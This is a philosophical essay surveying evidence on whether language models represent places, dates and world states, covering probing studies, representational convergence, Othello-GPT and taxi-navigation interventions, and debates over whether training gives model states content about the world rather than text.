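In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether probes could recover locations and dates from the activations of Llama-2 models. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. For dates, they used 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 dated newspaper headlines. Probes on the largest model predicted the locations of places around the world with an R² of 0.91. Scores rose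 through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. More flexible probes did hardly any better, so a simple weighted sum of the activations could recover the information.

Gurnee and Tegmark noticed a possible problem with their result. The activations might register only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn each country's coordinates from the training examples. The map would then be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they held out one country at a time from the probe's training examples. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, which is still far from chance. The probe tended to put the held-out countries in the right direction from the others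 but at the wrong coordinates. When they held out boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43. They called the evidence from these tests weak, which seems fair.

Garg tested how well one could do on these datasets from spelling alone, by counting short sequences of letters in each name. Some names contain strong clues to location. "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the name of the state, and many names in New York include a borough or a street number.

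| What the probe predicts | Spelling alone, R² | Llama-2 7B, R² | Llama-2 70B, R² | Share of the gap recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location, United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Location, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
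| Date, headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

For the world and the United States, then, the activations provide a good deal of information that spelling doesn't, but for New York they may add nothing. The shares are approximate because Garg had to assume a ceiling of 1, and because a better use of spelling would raise the floor.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a tougher comparison based on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words a given word tends to occur near. Predicting coordinates from the average of the vectors for the words in a place name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Many ordinary words were associated with location. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue". Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which already separate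 places that share a name, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for Llama-2 7B on the same places. The difference in precision was larger than these scores suggest, with a median error of 2,448 kilometres for the Wikipedia vectors and 758 kilometres for Llama-2.

R² can also be high when the information is coarse. Barenholtz calculated that putting every place at its country's average position would give an R² of at least 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. These figures probably understate what the activations contain, because differences between countries dominate when the probe is fitted. When Barenholtz removed everything that a linear formula could predict from the country and fitted a new probe to what remained, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

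Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. That is a good reason not to infer that Llama-2 contains a map, but no reason to deny that its activations carry soft information about places, since associations between words are one of the ways text carries this information. If anything, the success of static vectors makes it more plausible that information about places reaches the activations through text.

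*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) refines the method. It uses the same data on places and release dates, but looks for curves and surfaces in the activations of Llama-2 7B, instead of only a direction for each coordinate. This suits the curved shapes that Karkada and colleagues predict. For very local knowledge, the evidence is discouraging. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Chu, Wang and colleagues gave three recent open models coordinates in Los Angeles and London and asked them to describe the surroundings. Without further training, two of the models did worse than descriptions picked at random from the dataset, and the third did only slightly better. The scoring compared the models' wording with that of Airbnb listings, so it may have penalised accurate descriptions in a different style. A model that can't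 use coordinates might also do better with place names.

### Do different models converge on the same picture?

A photograph of a dog and a caption about it have the dog in common. If a network trained on images and a network trained on text organise their inputs in the same way, a natural explanation is that the world has shaped both. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between inputs in increasingly similar ways. They hypothesise that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

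Researchers compare two networks by the relations each finds between inputs, because the networks have different sizes and their individual activations don't correspond. For example, they might take 1,024 images with matching texts, find the ten nearest neighbours of each image in the vision model and of each text in the language model, and count how many neighbours the two lists share. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs.

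In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that a model's size alone can raise these scores. On measures of the whole pattern, two unrelated networks look more similar as the number of values in each activation vector grows relative to the number of inputs. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem. Depth affects both kinds of measure, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 40-layer model gives 1,280 pairs, and the best of 1,280 scores can be high by chance.

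Their correction is to shuffle the texts so that they no longer match the images, and then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This shows what scores chance produces for these particular models. If τ is a threshold that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

max(0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ))

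Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they measured alignment by centred kernel alignment, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. When they measured it by neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Much of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern was therefore an effect of scale. More capable models do increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but they don't agree about how far apart the neighbours are. The researchers call this weaker hypothesis Aristotelian.

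*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original Platonic hypothesis claims one of the strongest possible forms of agreement, but the evidence for it is neighbour overlap, one of the weaker forms. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but finds the Platonic hypothesis unclear, because a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation that other representations could converge on.

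Even perfect alignment would not show what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose that two networks both group foxes at dusk with dogs. The state they share could mean "dog", in which case the grouping is a mistake, or "dog or fox at dusk", in which case it is correct. The networks' patterns of similarity match in either case, and alignment measures compare only these patterns, so they can't show which meaning is correct. Landau and Keren think that determining the meaning would require an account of what the states do in each network and what counts as success for that network.

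Their argument seems right, and it applies to the Aristotelian version too. The evidence still has some value, because it is hard to explain why the same things are alike in both images and text unless both carry information about those things. Some of the match may come from people's choices of what to photograph and how to describe it.

### Beyond places and dates

Garg re-examined probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance, so wording can't explain that result. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements was 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements with one model and 55% accurate with a larger one, so it had not found a general sign of truth.

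Other probes read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg predicted the same attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy from the words of the conversations alone. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, the chatbot under study, played the users in these conversations, which were meant to reveal the attributes. The test therefore can't show whether the chatbot would pick up anything subtler about a real person.

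Barenholtz did a similar check with pairs of sentences, one describing pain and the other a matched control. Static vectors ranked the sentence about pain higher 85% to 88% of the time, and 25 language models did so 91% to 100% of the time. In both cases the information is about the situation the sentence describes, and is not evidence that the model feels anything.

The case for soft information is strongest where many people have written about a thing and its properties affect which words they use, as with the regions of well-known places, the rough periods of historical figures, the release dates of popular works and the order of the months. In these cases the probes work on names that were not in their training data, and the way people write explains why the correlation persists. Probes recover position within a country less well. For a particular school in Queens, Llama-2's activations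 may carry only what can be inferred from its name, although larger and newer models may do better. A model trained only on text can't distinguish two possibilities that no text distinguishes.

On a literal reading of Millikan's 2004 account, even the strongest of these correlations might not count as soft information for the model, because a probe can't show that the model has ever used them.

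## Does the model use the information it carries?

The rings in a tree's trunk carry information about past rainfall, which a botanist can read but the tree doesn't use. A probe may likewise find the location of Madrid in a model's activations even if the model's later layers don't use what the probe detects. In that case, the activations carry information about Madrid's location only in the way that tree rings carry information about rainfall.

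A model's activations could easily carry information that the model doesn't use. Mallory points out in *Representation in LLMs* that a medium can vary in ways that the operations using it aren't sensitive to. Researchers therefore have to check what a model does with the information its activations carry.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which computes the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, relative to a task, if it meets three criteria:

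1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, because philosophers will fill in the details differently.

A successful probe is enough to establish information. If Z is the property, h the activations and L the probe's expected surprisal at the correct answer, then

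I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

For example, if half of all subjects are singular and half plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's L is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers alter its activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while the answers from probes for other properties barely change. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using information about number, removing that information should move both towards 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its prediction might be worse, but this would not be evidence that it had been using information about number.

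Nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the information, so Harding requires the alteration to work on every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. In practice, this means trying several small, simple probes.

The test for misrepresentation starts with a model's mistake. Suppose that BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

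### Yetman's reply

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto, for instance, carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses the map for anything related to the ink.

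Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with a partly inaccurate one. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one whose map is right only about the highways will do well on the highways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about when a model has beliefs, also calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes.

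Yetman's examples show that an inaccurate map needn't cause failure, but they don't show that a map could be incapable of inaccuracy, and the second driver's map is mostly wrong. Yetman also argues that knowledge is representational although it can't be false. But a belief that counts as knowledge could usually have been false in other circumstances. The third criterion therefore seems worth keeping, at least as a requirement that error be possible.

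Yetman also objects to the way Harding ties each attribution of representation to a task. A map of Toronto should help explain a driver's trips between any two points in the city, not only the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Harding specifies the task partly to avoid solving the symbol grounding problem first. Yetman seems right about what we want from an explanation, but an experiment can only support claims about the tasks it covers. Someone who says that a model represents a feature in general should therefore test several tasks.

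### How an intervention works

The simplest intervention adds a vector to the activations:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the model's activations at some layer, v is a direction that researchers associate with a property, and α sets the size of the change. To find a direction for plural subjects, for example, they might subtract the average activations for singular subjects from the average for plural ones. They then run the rest of the network on x′ and check whether the output changes as it should if v represents the property. Adding a random vector of the same size instead shows how much the output would change under any disturbance.

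If changing the activations doesn't change the output, the model may still have been using the information. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, and a network can likewise have two independent routes to the same answer. A change in the output can also mislead, since the same activations may carry information about several properties. Harding therefore requires the outputs of probes for other properties to stay the same.

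### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The training data didn't describe the board or how the squares are arranged, such as that C4 is below B4.

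After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues showed that it had not simply memorised games by training another copy without any games that begin with C5, about a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

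They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues took a partial game and adjusted the model's activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because the network otherwise partly undid the change. If the board with that disc flipped had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the model's top eight predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's original predictions.

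The experiment also included 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. With the edit, the model made an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without it. This is particularly good evidence that the model uses the information, since it couldn't have learned which moves go with positions that never occurred in its training.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because the model encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turns and white on white's, so a probe for colour has to combine the code with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

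Nanda and colleagues used these directions to edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector. The model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc. The edits also narrow down what the directions represent. Adding the "mine" direction on white's turn makes the model treat the square as white, which it shouldn't do if the direction meant "black".

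The model's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often works out the legal moves before the layer where the probes first get the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use the board alongside any shortcuts.

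### From Dallas to Sacramento

Othello-GPT is a tiny model trained only on Othello games. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried something similar on a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they studied how it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

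They built a second network that approximates parts of the model using 30 million units called features, many of which respond to recognisable things such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others on this prompt, then tested the resulting diagram on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

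They then took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a drop in performance, because damage could produce many different wrong answers, but the hypothesis predicts this specific one.

Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are the successful cases. We can conclude that an internal representation of Texas sometimes guides the model's answers, but we can't tell how often this happens.

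### Good predictions without a map

Researchers often say that a network like Othello-GPT has a *world model*, which *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue that the usual tests for a world model are too easy in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

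They proposed two harder tests, called compression and distinction. In the compression test, a model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different situations, and the model should allow the continuations that tell them apart.

They tried these on models trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they treated as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by moves such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random walks.

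| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models score very well in the first two columns, but even the best fails the compression test half the time. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the third model's routes. It included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they randomly corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model didn't simply have the right map and make occasional random mistakes.

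The model trained on shortest routes normally gave valid directions 99% of the time. Forcing a random detour on 1% of its moves reduced this to 69%, and forcing one on 10% of its moves reduced it to 8%. Detours affected the random-walk model much less.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the same tests, but a version trained on championship games did badly. Li and colleagues' result therefore holds for the model whose internal board representation they edited, but not for every network that predicts Othello moves well.

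*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model carries over to new tasks by repeatedly training it a little further on small artificial datasets and examining how it generalises. A model that has learned Newton's mechanics should generalise in ways that fit those mechanics. Models trained on the orbits of planets predicted them well but consistently failed to apply Newton's laws to new problems. They behaved as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

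### Reopening the taxi and the planets

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the random-walk taxi model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time.

To test whether the model uses the taxi's position, they "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is just south of its destination, so the right move is north. They subtracted the direction for this intersection from the model's activations and added the direction for the intersection just west of the destination. If the model was using the taxi's position, it should now go east. In 200 such cases, the model made the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections, and never when they left the activations unchanged.

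They also found a "compass", a part of the activations that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

They attribute the bad routes to crowding. The model packs 4,516 intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which is very rare in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens. The signal for a different intersection can then be stronger, and the model makes a move that would be legal there.

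This looks like misrepresentation in Harding's sense, and the researchers in effect ran her third test. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the dominant signal was for a wrong intersection whose legal moves only partly overlapped with those of the true one. Strengthening the signal for the true intersection cut the probability of an illegal move in these cases by about 56%. Reinforcing the correct position throughout every ride raised the share of rides without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

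They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures were therefore real but arose later in the ride. The earlier comparison with randomly corrupted routes didn't rule this out, because the model's errors aren't random.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for the models trained on shortest routes. In such models, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% to 17% of intersections as reliably. Even the random-walk model may carry information it doesn't use. A linear formula recovers the latitude and longitude of its intersections with an R² of 0.988, but no one has shown that the model uses this layout.

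A model's design matters as well as its training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to the taxi models improved them substantially. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute the planet model's failure partly to its input format. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were unrelated at the start of training. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating a force that depends on distance.

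Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as numbers and added noise to the training positions. With a long record of past positions, the network learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, its activations came to encode the force of gravity. Both methods predict where the planet will go next, so good predictions alone don't show which one a network uses.

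### What an intervention leaves open

These experiments give good evidence that some networks use some of the information they carry. They give weaker evidence about what the features represent. Activating the California features made Claude answer "Sacramento", which we would expect whether those features represent California, the word "California", or whatever has Sacramento as its capital.

Testing the features on more tasks would rule out some of these candidates. If the same features also changed the model's answer about the state's largest city, "whatever has Sacramento as its capital" would become less plausible. Determining whether the features represent the state or the word "California" is much harder, because the model outputs only words, and an edit that changes its answers about California also changes which words follow "California". Yetman deliberately keeps the four conditions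 neutral on whether a model represents features of text or of the wider world.

### Are the later layers a consumer?

On Millikan's theory, a sign has content only if a consumer relies on it, and the later layers of a network are an obvious candidate for that consumer. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the same prediction error, so it fits the early layers' encoding of the Othello board to the later layers' response to that encoding, much as evolution fitted the bees' dance to the bees that follow it.

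We can split a 48-layer network in 47 places, and a middle layer will be on the producing side of some splits and the consuming side of others. One might object that this makes the division arbitrary, but a middle layer could consume one sign and produce another, because Millikan's consumers needn't be separate creatures. The frog's consumer, for example, is just the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. Harding's framework is meant to suit theories that emphasise either side, and Shea's theory doesn't need a separate consumer at all.

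A more serious difficulty is that an intervention shows only how the later layers respond now. The accidental network would respond to every edit exactly as the trained one does, yet on Millikan's theory it has no consumers. The later layers of a trained network are consumers only if their responses succeeded in training because the activations matched something. Editing the activations can't show whether the responses succeeded because the activations matched the position on the board or only a pattern in the lists of moves.

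## Does training make a model's states about the world, or only about text?

A bee's dance has the function of matching the nectar's location because bees that followed accurate dances brought home more nectar. Training can give a network's activations a similar function only if training is the kind of process that creates functions, and only if it rewards a match with the world and not just with more text.

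### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts a single network without copying it, whereas natural selection works on a population whose successful members leave copies. On each example, gradient descent computes the loss, which measures how wrong the output was. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss. *The New Associationism* (2026) stresses that the adjustments can be small and gradual because the loss comes from individual examples.

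Selection may not need a population. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) describes a single combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters, which somebody spins once a second to try to get a certain phrase. If all the wheels spin every time, this takes about 10²⁵ years on average, but if each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes. On Arthur's account, cumulative selection requires random variation, states that differ in how long they last, and enough continuity for later changes to build on earlier ones.

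Arthur counts neural networks as an example, but random variation fits them poorly because gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) identifies the variation as a network's initial random weights. Training then strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others.

For a theory of content, the randomness probably doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of these theories usually accept natural selection or "some other similar process" as the source of functions. A very small network shows how gradient descent could qualify. Let it have one input x, one activation a = wx, and two possible next words. It gives the first word the probability

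p = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

where v is the weight with which the output layer responds to the activation. If the first word does come next, and the loss is −ln p, gradient descent makes these changes, where η is a small step size:

change in w = η(1 − p)vx

change in v = η(1 − p)a

If the output layer ignores the activation, v is zero and training leaves w unchanged. Otherwise, training changes w to make the activation more useful to the output layer, and changes v so that the layer uses the activation better. The weights that produce the activation and those that respond to it therefore have their values partly because of what the activation did on past examples. The historical account of functions requires this kind of explanation. A weight that remains only because nothing ever depended on it does not get a function in this way.

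Dalla Riva instead classifies gradient descent as the development of an individual. In this scheme, the organisms are whole trained models, and selection acts on them as developers copy, modify or abandon them. But development can create functions too, as when a child learns from feedback. Selection among whole models also seems too coarse to explain why a network has a particular pattern of activations. More plausibly, gradient descent itself gives states their functions, and those functions depend on what the loss measures.

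### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. Their main argument that chatbots meet both conditions runs as follows:

1. People who live in the world wrote the training text, so a model's states carry information about the world, though indirectly.
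2. Post-training is a form of selection, in which states that help to produce preferred answers persist.
3. When people prefer answers for their factual accuracy, an answer's success depends on how the world is.
4. States that help the model give accurate answers therefore persist because they carry information about the world.
5. So these states have the function of carrying this information, and they misrepresent the world when they fail to.

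Their example starts with a model that already follows instructions. Human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then apply a method called direct preference optimisation. For a question x with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it reduces

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(P(A | x) / P₀(A | x)) − ln(P(B | x) / P₀(B | x))])

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

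In this formula, only the choice of which answer is A depends on the world outside the text, and the raters make that choice. Most of the objections below start from this fact.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't require the tuned model to be reliable. A model that often makes things up can still have states whose function is to track the facts, just as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg even though most fail. They limit the argument to subjects on which the raters emphasised accuracy, though they think other standards, such as helpfulness, also depend on the world, since advice is helpful only if it works.

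Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as post-training should determine whether a model has intentionality, when most of the model's abilities come from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content and a very capable system might have none. This seems right, but it leaves open which states post-training selected. If pre-training built a state that tracks the location of Madrid, and post-training hardly changed it, then post-training explains at most why the state is still there, not why it exists. That may be enough to give the state a function on accounts that define function by recent selection, under which penguins' flippers no longer count as failed wings.

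They also discuss a network that goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with exactly the weights of a fully tuned chatbot. On their view, its states have whatever content pre-training can give them but lack any content that the chatbot's states get from tuning, even though the two networks would answer every question identically.

### The argument from pre-training

Pre-training rewards nothing except giving a high probability to the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even this can sometimes select for states about the world, a claim they hold "more tentatively", in the words of their 2026 summary. The argument is about economy:

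1. There are far more ways to describe the world than there are states of the world to describe.
2. A network could predict text by memorising sequences of words or by tracking the hidden causes that produced them.
3. Tracking hidden causes takes far fewer weights when many different sequences have the same cause.
4. A network's weights are limited, so training favours states that track hidden causes.
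5. Where those causes lie outside language, the states acquire the function of carrying information about things outside language.

Suppose people write about the capitals of 200 countries in 1,000 different wordings. Memorising every combination would take 200,000 entries, but storing the capitals and the wordings separately would take only 1,200. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that predicting text better is mathematically equivalent to compressing it better. Their best example is Othello-GPT, whose internal representation of the board helped it predict moves. They accept that board games have unusually strict rules, and that ordinary text may push a model towards this kind of representation only in limited areas.

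The fifth step is the weak point. The nearest hidden cause of a sentence is usually what its writer believed, or wanted readers to believe. A network can better predict the next word on a flat-earther's website by tracking the writer's opinion than by tracking the shape of the earth. Dalla Riva's theorem shows that if people would write exactly the same texts whether a belief of theirs was true or false, tracking whether it is true does not help a network predict those texts.

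But false beliefs usually leave traces in what people write. Suppose all the maps of a coast omit a reef, and ships keep sinking there. A network that has to predict both map captions and wreck reports might do better with a state that tracks the reef than with one that tracks the mapmakers' beliefs. The argument is strongest where many people have written independently about the effects of the same thing, and weak where everyone has copied a single source.

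Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set up a task about the world. For example, a model given a few colour words with their numerical codes may produce a suitable code for "cyan". They think the model selects suitable activations as it runs. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because no activation persists as a result of having led to a correct code.

### Are the functions about the wrong things?

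Coelho Mollo and Millière trace the central worry to Patrick Butlin in 2021. A language model's history of learning does give its states functions, but if training only ever checked the model's words against other words, those functions would be to track words rather than the world. Butlin does not reject the historical approach, and *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), which does, lists him as an advocate of that approach.

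*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the worry further, arguing that developers train language models to predict tokens throughout training, so if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about correlations between tokens. This is inaccurate for post-training, because a model that learns from ratings is not predicting anybody's next token. Even for pre-training, the conclusion doesn't follow from the objective alone, because a process can reward one result while the states or behaviours it shapes have to match something else to achieve that result. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever leaves more offspring, but the bee's dance is about nectar.

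*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, applies the objection to both pre-training and fine-tuning. It concludes that a pre-trained model's activations represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly says of pre-training that the occurrence of "Paris" with "France" and "capital" is a pattern in human language about the world, not in the world itself.

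Both descriptions can be true of the same state. The state that helps to predict map captions and wreck reports matches a pattern in words, but it is hard to say what unites that pattern without mentioning the reef. This is a reason to prefer the reef as what such a state represents. Martínez used similar reasoning to argue that the frog's state represents the fly. The reasoning gives much less support to the claim that a state represents something in the world when the state tracks only which words occur together, such as one for a stock phrase.

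Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model's answers succeed or fail depending on how their readers judge them, whereas a frog goes hungry when its detector misfires. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters".

A borrowed standard can't be the whole problem. A sheepdog's skill at tracking sheep exists partly because shepherds decide which dogs to breed, but the dog still sees sheep. A language model has nothing like the dog's eyes, so its answers can respond to a change in the world only if somebody writes about the change. Cojocariu is right that this makes it very different from the animals for which philosophers developed these theories. It is less clear whether this difference rules out content, since most people's thoughts about uranium also depend on what others have told them. Cojocariu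 would answer that those people first connected with the world as a child does with cats before learning the word "cat", and that no test in language can show whether a system has this connection. On that view, the details of training hardly matter, because the connection comes from an organism's own experience and doesn't involve representations.

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* starts from a different kind of representation. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if a tourist tries to use it in Brussels, because there are norms for its proper use. Ruyant argues that a whole language model represents, in this sense, a class of *appropriate texts*. The model's makers construct this class by removing duplicated paragraphs and texts with blacklisted words, judging quality partly by similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and then tuning the model towards the answers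 they want. On Ruyant's view, a chatbot's reply is usually a fictional example of such a text.

Ruyant's claim is about the model as a tool for its users, so it doesn't directly contradict a claim about the activations inside it. A network might need states about Madrid to produce appropriate text about Madrid. But training could be selecting for the standard Ruyant identifies, which is appropriateness. Accuracy is only one part of that standard, so a false statement that is polite and well organised may meet it better than a true one that is rude.

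### A false belief that all the raters share

Suppose every rater wrongly believes that bats are blind. When the model gives two answers to a question about whether bats can see, the raters choose the one that says bats are blind, and tuning strengthens some internal state that leads to that answer. What does that state represent?

The network's state about bats can't have persisted by carrying the information that bats are blind, since they aren't. So the fourth step of the argument from post-training fails here. The comparison with the frog also fails, because a frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, so its mistakes don't help explain why frogs still snap. The network's mistake about bats got the same reward as a true answer would have.

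Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that tuning may select a general rule across many answers, as evolution did for the bees' dance. If the rule is that the model's states should match the facts, the state about bats breaks it. But suppose the raters were right about 950 of 1,000 questions. Matching the facts would then account for only 950 of the rewards, while matching the raters' beliefs would account for all 1,000.

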